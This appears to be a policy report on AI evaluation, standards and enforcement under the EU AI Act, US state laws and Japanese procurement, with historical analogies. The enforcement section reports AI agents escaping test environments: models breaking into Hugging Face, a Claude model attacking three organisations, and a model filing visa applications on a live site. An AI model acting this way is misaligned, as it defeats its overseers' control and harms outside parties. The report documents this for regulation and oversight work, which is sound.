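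The European Union cited delays in standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. Companies would have faced much higher costs if they had to comply without these. This is a fair argument, because a small firm selling exam-marking software would have had to decide for itself what level of accuracy the law required, perhaps with no national authority to ask.

A drawback of the sixteen-month postponement is that it gives providers more time to get systems onto the market under the old rules. The Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type of system by then, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

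Missing standards could also create work for outside assessors. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also followed standards, or an official substitute, covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. EN 18286 covers a separate duty concerning the provider's organisation. If no other standards are available by August 2028, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor.

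The official substitute is a *common specification*, which the Commission can write itself and which carries the same presumption. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which is quicker but doesn't shift the burden of proof.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, argue that some legal uncertainty is useful because regulators and firms have to work out together what abstract requirements mean in practice, and that settling the meaning too early would cut this learning short. But in their account, firms learn because enforced rules put pressure on them to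 adapt. The omnibus removed much of that pressure for at least 16 months, so it may have reduced the learning without resolving the uncertainty.

As of December 2026, providers of listed high-risk systems have just under a year to prepare. The omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards to help firms comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, which adds to the standards bodies' work.

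### Why the code of practice carries less weight

Developers of general-purpose models cannot yet use a harmonised standard. Their duties have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for those duties. The European Parliament notes that the Commission instead refers developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Developers of the riskiest models who sign the Code's safety chapter commit to evaluating those models and, in many cases, to bringing in outside evaluators.

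The AI Act lets a developer rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. But codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", as the European Union restated in the omnibus. If the Commission suspects that a developer who followed the code ran weak tests for biological dangers, the developer can offer its adherence as evidence, and the Commission can weigh it against the other evidence. If the developer had instead followed a cited standard covering the same duty, the Commission would have to start by assuming that it had complied.

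The difference probably reflects how the two documents are produced. A harmonised standard requires a formal request, a public enquiry and a citation with legal force, and member states can challenge it afterwards. The experts wrote the code faster because they skipped most of these steps. The original Act would have let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. The omnibus removed that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect, and now requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

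The code still has considerable practical weight. The Commission judged it adequate in August 2025, so it would find it awkward to argue that a developer that followed the code fully had broken the law. A developer that refuses to sign must show that it complies with the law by other adequate means. Meta refused when the code came out, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The code may also affect people outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation, so EU rules need not spread. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and keeping a different model for each market would be expensive, so signatories will probably apply the code worldwide.

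### Defences, explanations and audits in American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states supply many of the binding rules (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Some states have used NIST's framework, which is voluntary at the federal level.

| State law | Position in December 2026 | Use of standards | Outside audit |
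|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Following a NIST document can support a defence | Not required |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Replaced before its duties applied | Following NIST's framework could have supported a defence | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers explain how they incorporate standards | Not required, but they describe their use of outside assessors |
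| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework, much as in California | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Required every year from 2028 |

Texas bans a short list of intentional abuses, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation itself in one of several ways, including testing, adversarial or otherwise, and internal review. Internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

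A bad test result can therefore protect the Texan company that finds it. This partly answers the worry that companies will avoid tests whose results could be used against them. The NIST part of the defence is harder to apply. The profile lists more than 200 suggested actions and has no pass mark, so a court would have to decide how many amount to substantial compliance. The defence may also matter less than it appears to, since the state already has to prove intent for most violations.

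Colorado's version was stricter. A company had to find and fix the violation, comply with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and prove all of this to the attorney general. The legislature first postponed the act to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the act with a narrower law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law concentrates on notice, explanation and human review for people affected by such decisions. It drops the duty to run a risk-management programme, along with the NIST defence.

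California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The state does not choose the standards, so a developer that explained why it had adopted very few might satisfy this part of the law. But developers must also follow their published frameworks. A promise in one to run a particular evaluation before each release is therefore enforceable, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

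New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely. The state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. How demanding an audit is depends on the document the auditor checks against. If that document is the developer's own framework, the audit can show whether the company kept its promises, but a company with weak promises will pass easily.

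American states moved faster than the EU because they accepted less precise documents. Texas could name an existing NIST profile, and California left the choice to developers. The EU wanted standards exact enough to shift the burden of proof, and more than three years after first requesting them, it has one such standard. Neither approach has yet made a government institute's test the legal measure of whether an AI system is safe.

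### Japan's purchasing rules

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties for private companies. It relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe. The government has more direct influence as a customer. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI builds on a May 2025 guideline from the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital policy. Under that approach, each ministry has a chief AI officer, and officials use checklists when they prepare tenders and contracts.

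The guideline is addressed to officials and creates no general duty for companies. It binds a company when a ministry copies a requirement into a tender. A supplier bidding for the contract must then show that it meets the requirement. If it wins the contract but doesn't meet the requirement, the ministry can use the remedies in the contract. A ministry could, for instance, require a supplier to test its assistant with methods from Japan's AI Safety Institute and hand over the results. The supplier would have to run the test to win the contract, even though the institute has no power to order it.

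Purchase conditions can also influence products that the government doesn't buy. A company that has built better logging and testing into a product for a ministry may find it cheaper to sell banks the same version than to maintain two. Since Japanese firms tend to treat ministry guidance as an order, some may adopt the requirements before they bid.

However, a Japanese supplier that builds on an American model may be unable to provide information the American developer won't share. A ministry that badly wants the product may then waive the condition. Members of the public who are harmed by the system also have no obvious way to enforce the contract.

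### Rules that nobody voted for

Critics object that a voluntary document can become law in this way without a vote. NIST wrote its framework as advice, and no legislature debated the text, but compliance with a companion document can now help decide whether a company is liable in Texas. Voluntary measures can also take on the force of regulation without a statute. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect voluntary commitments to become common standards and market expectations that work like regulation.

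In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's members in the committee's own survey, and that industry has to take part because the work is so technical. But the Commission has no official figures, and the membership list it can see does not give the experts' employers. A head count also doesn't show which clients an independent consultant has. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

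Defenders can answer that legislatures voted for these arrangements. EU lawmakers wrote the duties and decided that a cited standard would carry a presumption of conformity, and Texas lawmakers chose to name NIST. Companies can still comply in another way. The courts have also added controls. In a 2016 case about defective stone in an Irish building, the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their preparation. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

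This is a good answer for technical details, which no parliament could sensibly debate line by line. It is less convincing when following the standard is the only affordable way to comply, as it may be for a small firm. Formal objections come only after the standard takes effect, and the Commission maintains that the 2024 ruling on public access does not cover drafts or minutes.

Laws that refer to the "most recent version" of a document are harder to defend, because the legislature has approved a text it hasn't seen. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. If NIST made a similar change to the Generative AI Profile, the defence available in Texas would change without a vote by the state's legislature.

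Legislators could reduce the problem by delegating only the methods. If the energy regulator's own rule set the 1% limit, a standards body could improve the gas test's sampling and marking without a new law, but anyone who wanted to raise the limit to 2% would have to propose it in public.

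## Using test results in investigations and enforcement

A bank that gets a warning based on a government test has little reason to dispute the test, but a developer facing a fine or a ban will look for every weakness in it. The regulator then needs to identify the version of the model it tested, describe a method that someone else can repeat, and produce complete records of the runs and the error rates of the scoring. It also needs to link the result to a legal duty, because a test may prove that a model is dangerous without proving that anyone broke the law.

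Almost all the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped lack the power to act on their findings. The EU AI Office has that power, so its procedure is the most useful one to examine in full.

### Requests, tests, orders and fines

The Commission and its AI Office can use four articles of the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
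|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The information was insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
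| Article 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The Office normally has to request information before it tests a model. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission's *Article 92* allows a compliance test only if that information is insufficient. The Office can also test a model to investigate a *systemic risk*, the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

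Some enforcement orders depend on test results. Under the European Union's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer just for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking a test, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini pointed out in The Next Web. Before these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the EU had to rely on persuasion. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June.

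### A hypothetical case

Suppose a university laboratory tests a model on sale in the EU, with its safeguards on, and gets working instructions for attacking hospital software in 12 of 200 attempts. The developer has said its safeguards stop more than 99% of such requests.

The laboratory's report starts the case. Reports can also come from the public and from companies that build on a model, and the AI Office has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office's scientific panel can formally alert it to a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Some near misses go unreported because the rules that Schwab and colleagues studied generally don't require anyone to report them.

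At this stage the evidence only has to justify a closer look, but the laboratory should still record the model's exact version, the date and every prompt, since the developer could change the model the next day. The Office should immediately ask the developer to keep a copy of that version.

Next, the Office requests the tests behind the 99% figure, including the raw results and a history of changes to the safeguards. Requesting these before the Office runs its own tests is useful because the developer has to commit to an account without knowing what the Office will find. If the developer repeats the 99% claim and its own records contradict it, the Commission may already have a case against the developer for supplying misleading information.

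If the documents don't settle the matter, the Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand whatever access the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. It can also require the developer to stop logging the testers' work. This prevents the developer from seeing the test questions and fixing only the faults they reveal, but the testers then hold the only complete record and have to preserve it carefully.

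A contractor working for the Office then makes 1,000 attempts on the version that the laboratory used, and an AI grader marks 40 answers as harmful. These results are evidence of a past breach. The contractor should run the same test on the current version to find out whether the public still needs protection.

The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply and can request an extension. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. Twenty-one days may be enough to check a calculation but not to repeat weeks of adversarial testing by experts. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file under confidentiality terms, while its own staff see redacted documents.

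Suppose those experts show that the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, which could account for about ten of the 40. The Commission might answer that the grader also misses a fifth of harmful answers, and that correcting for both errors gives a rate of about 3.8%.

Even if nobody disputed the 3.8% figure, it would not in itself prove a violation, because the AI Act sets no limit on harmful answers. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission would have to show, for example, that the developer never tried this kind of attack, or that it knew the safeguards were weak and released the model anyway. It could be much easier to prove that the developer gave misleading information about its safeguards.

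The remedy should depend on how the current version of the model performs. If it produces only one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts, the Commission would struggle to justify a recall, though it could still fine the developer for the earlier breach. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. Before doing so, it should test the repaired model with new questions, in case the developer has fixed only the examples in the file.

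When serious damage is imminent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. Testing can be less complete at that stage, but the Commission must show why it cannot wait.

Finally, the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, normally within two months, and the courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a merger case from 2005, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, even on complex questions where the Commission has some discretion. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, up to ten years in most cases. By the time judges examine the hospital case, the developer may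 have withdrawn the model. If nobody can rerun the test by then, its value as evidence depends on the saved transcripts.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's first prominent cases have not gone beyond the request for information. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

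Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Its requests covered the security of test environments, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

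Bloomberg dates the requests about the breaches to October, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have received a second, more specific set after the August round. The Commission asked for further details and whether the agents had breached any organisation based in the EU.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has therefore neither opened formal proceedings nor found that either company broke the law.

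The evidence so far comes from the companies, not from a government test. Company evidence is suitable here because the Commission mainly needs to know what the companies did to contain their agents. Testing the models again could show that they can escape, but only records from the time can show whether anyone had assessed that risk, how the test environment was set up and when staff noticed the breach.

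### Does the research exemption apply?

Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers argued in October that the exemption puts such testing outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

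Article 55 of the Act gives the Commission some support. It requires developers of the riskiest models to address systemic risks from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. Lawmakers would have had little reason to mention development if the exemption covered everything that happens in a laboratory. The companies could reply that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and then covers risks passed on to customers because of how the developer built it.

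The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did reach real organisations, but an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

Which version escaped may matter more. The wording of the exemption doesn't seem to cover a model that was already on sale, but the companies have a much stronger argument if the model was unreleased. They could also point out that they disclosed the breaches before the Commission's power to fine them took effect. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission might have to show that a failure continued after 2 August 2026.

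If the companies won, the AI Office would have little authority over escapes during pre-release tests, but ordinary computer misuse laws would still apply.

### Enforcing without a test

A regulator without its own test can still check whether a firm kept the required documents, told the truth and reported incidents. It can also punish a firm for failing to test, which was part of the US case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition. These duties are easier to enforce because it is simple to prove that a report is missing.

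But a developer could carefully document a dangerous model and meet every duty of this kind. The regulator might suspect that the model's safeguards were too weak, but it would have only the developer's figures to work with. Under the AI Act it would also lack the evaluation it needs to order a reduction in systemic risk.

Outside the EU, most regulators are in an even weaker position. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the authorities they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that reporting duties mostly use channels built for other laws. A financial supervisor may therefore learn that an AI product disrupted a bank but have no power to question the developer of the product's underlying model.

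### The AI Office's contractors

The AI Office has had to build its testing capacity quickly. By March 2025, it had carried out no technical evaluations, while AISI had evaluated 16 models (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, *Looking Ahead*, 2025). By mid-2026, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

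It is also buying outside help through a €9.08 million tender in six parts, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Five parts cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social risks. Contractors on these parts develop risk models and tests, write a standard procedure for assessing risk, and monitor developments. The sixth part pays for software to evaluate AI agents.

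The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group working on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The group's work includes threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, which is developing the biological tests, already had a similar contract with the American testing centre, then called CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Using the same specialists should make European and American results easier to compare, but SecureBio could overlook the same danger in both sets of tests.

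In late 2025 the Commission also awarded contracts to METR and Epoch AI for work on loss of control, and hired the American testing company EquiStamp, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). METR, a non-profit, says its contract is for technical assistance with the Office's methods of assessing loss-of-control risks, and provides a small part of its income. To have METR test a particular company's model for a case, the Commission would have to appoint it as an independent expert.

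OpenAI or Anthropic might object to such an appointment. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, along with any shared staff or resources. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but developers give it significant free access to their models and work with it on evaluations and incident investigations. None of this automatically disqualifies METR, and the Commission need not end an appointment unless a developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. Judging independence is still difficult for the Commission, because people often learn to test these models by working with the companies that make them.

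### Testing support for national authorities

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce the rules for most AI products, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these authorities will not have a laboratory that can test such products. The European Commission's *Article 84* therefore requires the Commission to designate at least one Union AI testing support structure. It would test products at the request of national authorities or the Commission, develop new testing methods and give independent technical advice. It is meant to strengthen member states' capacity, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*.

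The Commission appears not to have set one up. There was no known designation by early December 2026, and no known case of a national authority using one. Lexis+ reported that the Commission listed procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models first among its AI Act priorities for 2026, which may help explain the delay.

The gap would matter more if the duties for high-risk systems had begun in August. The duties for hiring software now start in December 2027, but a new laboratory needs time before then to recruit specialists and try out its methods. If it opens only when the duties begin, the first authorities to use it may have to wait for a test that can support a decision.

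The European Union's rules for the scientific panel let national authorities ask it for help with enforcement. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and most work in academia. They could tell an authority whether a test of hiring software was sound, but they are not set up to run 3,000 job applications through the software.

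### Defending a borrowed test

A regulator that relies on a contractor has to defend the contractor's choices about how to run a test. A developer may ask why the hospital test used those 1,000 prompts after the person who chose them has left the contractor. The contract should therefore give the regulator the test code, the prompts, the full records and the grader's error rates, and require the contractor to explain the method in a hearing.

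A regulator may not be able to use results from another government's institute in enforcement. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the AI Office and AISI could recognise each other's evaluation results. That would work well for setting priorities, but the terms on which a developer gave AISI access may rule out using the results against that developer. The AI Office would usually do better to borrow AISI's method and rerun the test with its own legal access.

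A developer could contest the result of the hospital test in several ways.

| Developer's objection | Possible answer from the regulator |
|---|---|
| The test used an outdated version | The records identify the version on sale when the breach occurred, and a second test covers the current one |
| Nobody can repeat the result | Another team used the same settings and got a similar rate |
| The AI grader made mistakes | Human experts marked a sample, and the finding survives correction for the grader's errors |
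| Customers would never write such prompts | The duty covers misuse, and attackers have used similar prompts |
| The contractor has ties to a competitor | The contractor declared its interests, and a team without such ties checked the result |
| The questions are secret | The developer's outside experts could inspect them |
| The model has broken no numerical limit | The developer breached its duty to assess and reduce the risk, and the result is evidence of that |

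The regulator can give some of these answers only if it prepared for them before the dispute. For instance, it cannot retest a deleted version or ask human experts to mark transcripts that nobody saved.

The developer may also submit its own test, perhaps showing that its safeguards failed in only two of 1,000 attempts. The regulator should not dismiss this test merely because the developer paid for it. The two tests may have used different prompts or given the attacker a different number of tries. If the records don't explain the difference in results, the two sides could have a third laboratory run a new test, agreeing beforehand on the version of the system, a set of new prompts and a marking guide.

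## Keeping tests and rules up to date

A test may be obsolete by the time a court has ruled on it. A testing body can revise its methods in months, but a regulator that wants to change a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, answer comments and prepare to defend the result in court, which can take years.

In October 2026, voluntary guidance moved faster than legislation. Anthropic disclosed that month that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during tests in May and August. Later in the month, NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The British government wants a legal route for reporting AI near misses, but in *Britain steps up national defences against growing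 AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised only to explore changes to a cybersecurity bill, with the details still to be worked out.

Regulators have little time to act on a new danger. According to a summary in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, recent freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If regulators took two years to change a rule in response to a closed model's hacking skills, criminals could download a model with the same skills long before the change reached firms.

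### Five maintenance tasks

Suppose the energy regulator has made the 300-case gas test binding on suppliers. Keeping it current involves five tasks, in this order.

| Task | What it involves for the gas test | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version control | Number and date each edition, and archive its questions, marking guide, AI grader and settings | Testing body |
| 2. Retiring saturated tests | Replace cases that have leaked or that no longer separate good assistants from bad ones | Testing body proposes, regulator approves |
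| 3. Re-testing after updates | Test again when the model, its instructions or its filters change | Supplier reports the change, and the testing body or an accredited laboratory runs the test |
| 4. Notice to regulators | Explain what has changed in the test and how scores have moved | Testing body |
| 5. Transition dates | Decide when the old edition closes and how long old passes count | Regulator |

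Testers can easily forget to include the AI grader in version control. If its developer updates or withdraws it, the same answers may get different marks. Test settings also affect results. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. If testers doubled the limit between editions without telling the regulator, the regulator could mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

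Before switching to a new edition of the test, the testing body should run the old and new editions on the same ten or so assistants. If the assistants fail 0.5% of the old cases and 1.5% of the new ones, the new cases may be harder, or the old ones may have leaked. The regulator needs to know which before it applies its 1% limit to the new edition, because otherwise a technical revision could make the law three times as strict without anyone deciding to tighten it.

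Re-testing depends on the supplier knowing that something has changed. A developer might update the underlying model without telling the supplier, so the supplier's contract should require notice. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), developers' safety policies include evaluations before deployment, during training and afterwards, but these cover dangerous capabilities, not advice about boilers. A full test after every edit to the assistant's instructions would be excessive, so the regulator could require 300 cases after a small change and 3,000 after a change of model.

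### Workplace chemicals

The United States has long had separate agencies recommend and set limits on workplace chemicals. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies hazards and recommends exposure limits, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces the binding ones.

A 1970 law let OSHA adopt its first set of limits quickly, without hearings or public comment, and it did so in 1971, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992). That power lasted only two years, after which OSHA mostly regulated one substance at a time. In October 1991 Thomas Donahue of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, told a Senate committee that OSHA had issued just 21 major health standards in 20 years. He called the process "frustrating and painfully slow", as Multinational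 Monitor (1992) reported.

In January 1989 OSHA tried to bring its exposure limits up to date with a single rule, drawing on newer limits from a professional association of industrial hygienists, the ACGIH (H2O's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*). It considered 428 substances. OSHA (1993) later reported that it had lowered 212 limits, set limits for 164 substances that had none, left 51 unchanged and raised one.

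Industry groups and the AFL-CIO took OSHA to court, challenging its procedure and its findings on many individual substances, according to Judge Fay's opinion. On 7 July 1992 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule. OSHA had grouped industries into broad sectors and drawn general conclusions about what each could afford and achieve. But the court required evidence for each substance that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible, according to LSD.Law's summary. A stay let OSHA keep enforcing the 1989 limits for a while (OSHA, 1993). From 22 March 1993 it enforced only the older limits, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

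In 1972 NIOSH recommended a carbon monoxide limit of 35 parts per million, averaged over the working day, when OSHA's limit was 50. The 1989 rule lowered OSHA's limit to 35, and the court's decision put it back to 50, where it remains. A garage with an average of 45 parts per million would have complied in 1988, exceeded the limit in 1991 and complied again by the summer of 1993. OSHA concedes that many of its limits are outdated and now publishes tables that list NIOSH's recommendations beside its own limits, but employers don't have to follow the stricter figures.

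The court's concern was reasonable, because a general argument that science has advanced does not show that any particular limit is right. But the court required evidence for individual limits only when OSHA changed them. The 1971 limits, which OSHA had adopted without such findings, stayed in force.

An American regulator that raised 50 AI thresholds at once because "models have improved" could lose in the same way. The testing body could reduce this risk by collecting evidence for each threshold whenever it revised a test, including the harm expected at the current limit and the cost of meeting a stricter one. The regulator would then have most of its case ready when it proposed a new rule.

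### Voting machines

In the US, responsibility for voting machine standards and testing is split among a federal commission, private laboratories and the states. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) adopts the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, with help from NIST and three advisory bodies. Accredited private laboratories test machines against the guidelines, and the EAC certifies those that pass. The guidelines are compulsory only where state law requires them. States can rely on the federal guidelines, use parts of them or write their own, according to Clear Ballot (2025), a company that makes voting systems.

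Version 1.0 dates from 2005. Its full replacement, version 2.0, took much longer than planned.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | An advisory committee is due to vote on the draft of version 2.0 |
| First half of 2018 | Expected adoption |
| 10 February 2021 | Actual adoption |
| November 2022 | First laboratory accredited to test against version 2.0 |
| November 2023 | Applications for new systems under the old versions close |
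| 7 July 2025 | First system certified |

An archived copy of the Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* gives the expected date, and the commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025) gives the adoption date. Part of the delay was political. The four-seat commission needs three votes to adopt guidelines, but it had only two members from spring 2018 until early 2019.

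After the guidelines were adopted, it took almost four years and five months to certify the first machine under them, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0. The laboratory SLI Compliance tested it. In *The EAC Announces First Certified Voting System to Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2025), the Election Assistance Commission called the certification a major milestone.

By then, the old versions had been closed to new designs for almost 20 months. The commission's policy is to retire an old version one year after it accredits the first laboratory for the new one, according to Ballotpedia's *Deprecation (migration) of Voluntary Voting Systems Guidelines 1.0 and 1.1, November 2023*. After November 2023, manufacturers could still apply to make limited changes to certified machines, but new designs had to meet version 2.0 (Election Assistance Commission, 2023). Elections did not depend on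 the new version because older certified machines stayed in use, but during those months counties could not buy a machine certified to version 2.0.

It was sensible to wait until a laboratory could run the new test before starting the transition, but there may still be no machine that can pass it. The regulator in the gas example could keep the old edition in use until at least two suppliers had passed the new one. It would also need to set a final date, because otherwise suppliers could keep the easier test in use by not submitting machines for the harder one.

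### Encryption modules and the queue

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data inside a product such as a phone or a router. American federal agencies have to protect sensitive data with modules that meet a NIST standard, FIPS 140. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and a programme that NIST runs with Canada's cybersecurity agency reviews their reports and certifies the modules.

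NIST published FIPS 140-2 in 2001 and its successor, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019. According to Encryption Consulting, a firm that advises on the transition, the programme stopped accepting new submissions under the old standard in September 2021 and moved the remaining old certificates to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. Vendors had five years between the two dates. *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (Gervis, 2025) explains that after the second date, vendors can no longer use an old certificate to support new federal sales. Agencies can keep old modules in existing systems, so they did not all have to replace working equipment on one day, but modules tested to a 2001 standard may stay in service for years.

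Even a long transition did not clear the queue. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed 181 modules on 30 November, ten weeks after the old certificates lapsed. Of the 172 it named, 69 were under review and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to resolve comments, so NIST was not the only cause of delay. One storage drive had been pending review since August 2025, but NIST may not have caused that wait either, because a laboratory must pay a fee before a review can begin. More modules are at an earlier stage, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) listed 218 that were still with laboratories in February.

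Modules can wait much longer for review to start than they spend in review. An Amazon module waited 329 days, then spent 48 days in review and comments, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, part of a project that tracks security certificates. An Intel module waited 250 days and needed another 91, according to sec-certs. Laboratory testing comes before this wait. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months, though Keyfactor sells security products and has a reason to make customers hurry.

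A certificate covers a particular version of a module. If a vendor fixes a security flaw, it may have to choose between selling the repaired version without a certificate and selling the certified version with the flaw. AI suppliers would face this choice far more often because they change their products so frequently. If a gas assistant waited 329 days for review, its supplier would probably have replaced the model before the review finished. Before setting a transition date, the regulator should therefore check how many tests its laboratories can finish each month. It could also let a supplier release an urgent repair after a short test and complete the full test later.

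### How quickly AI tests wear out

A test is *saturated* when the best systems all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. AI tests saturate quickly. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, appeared in August 2024, when the best model solved 17.5% of them without hints. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve almost all of the exercises the company used.

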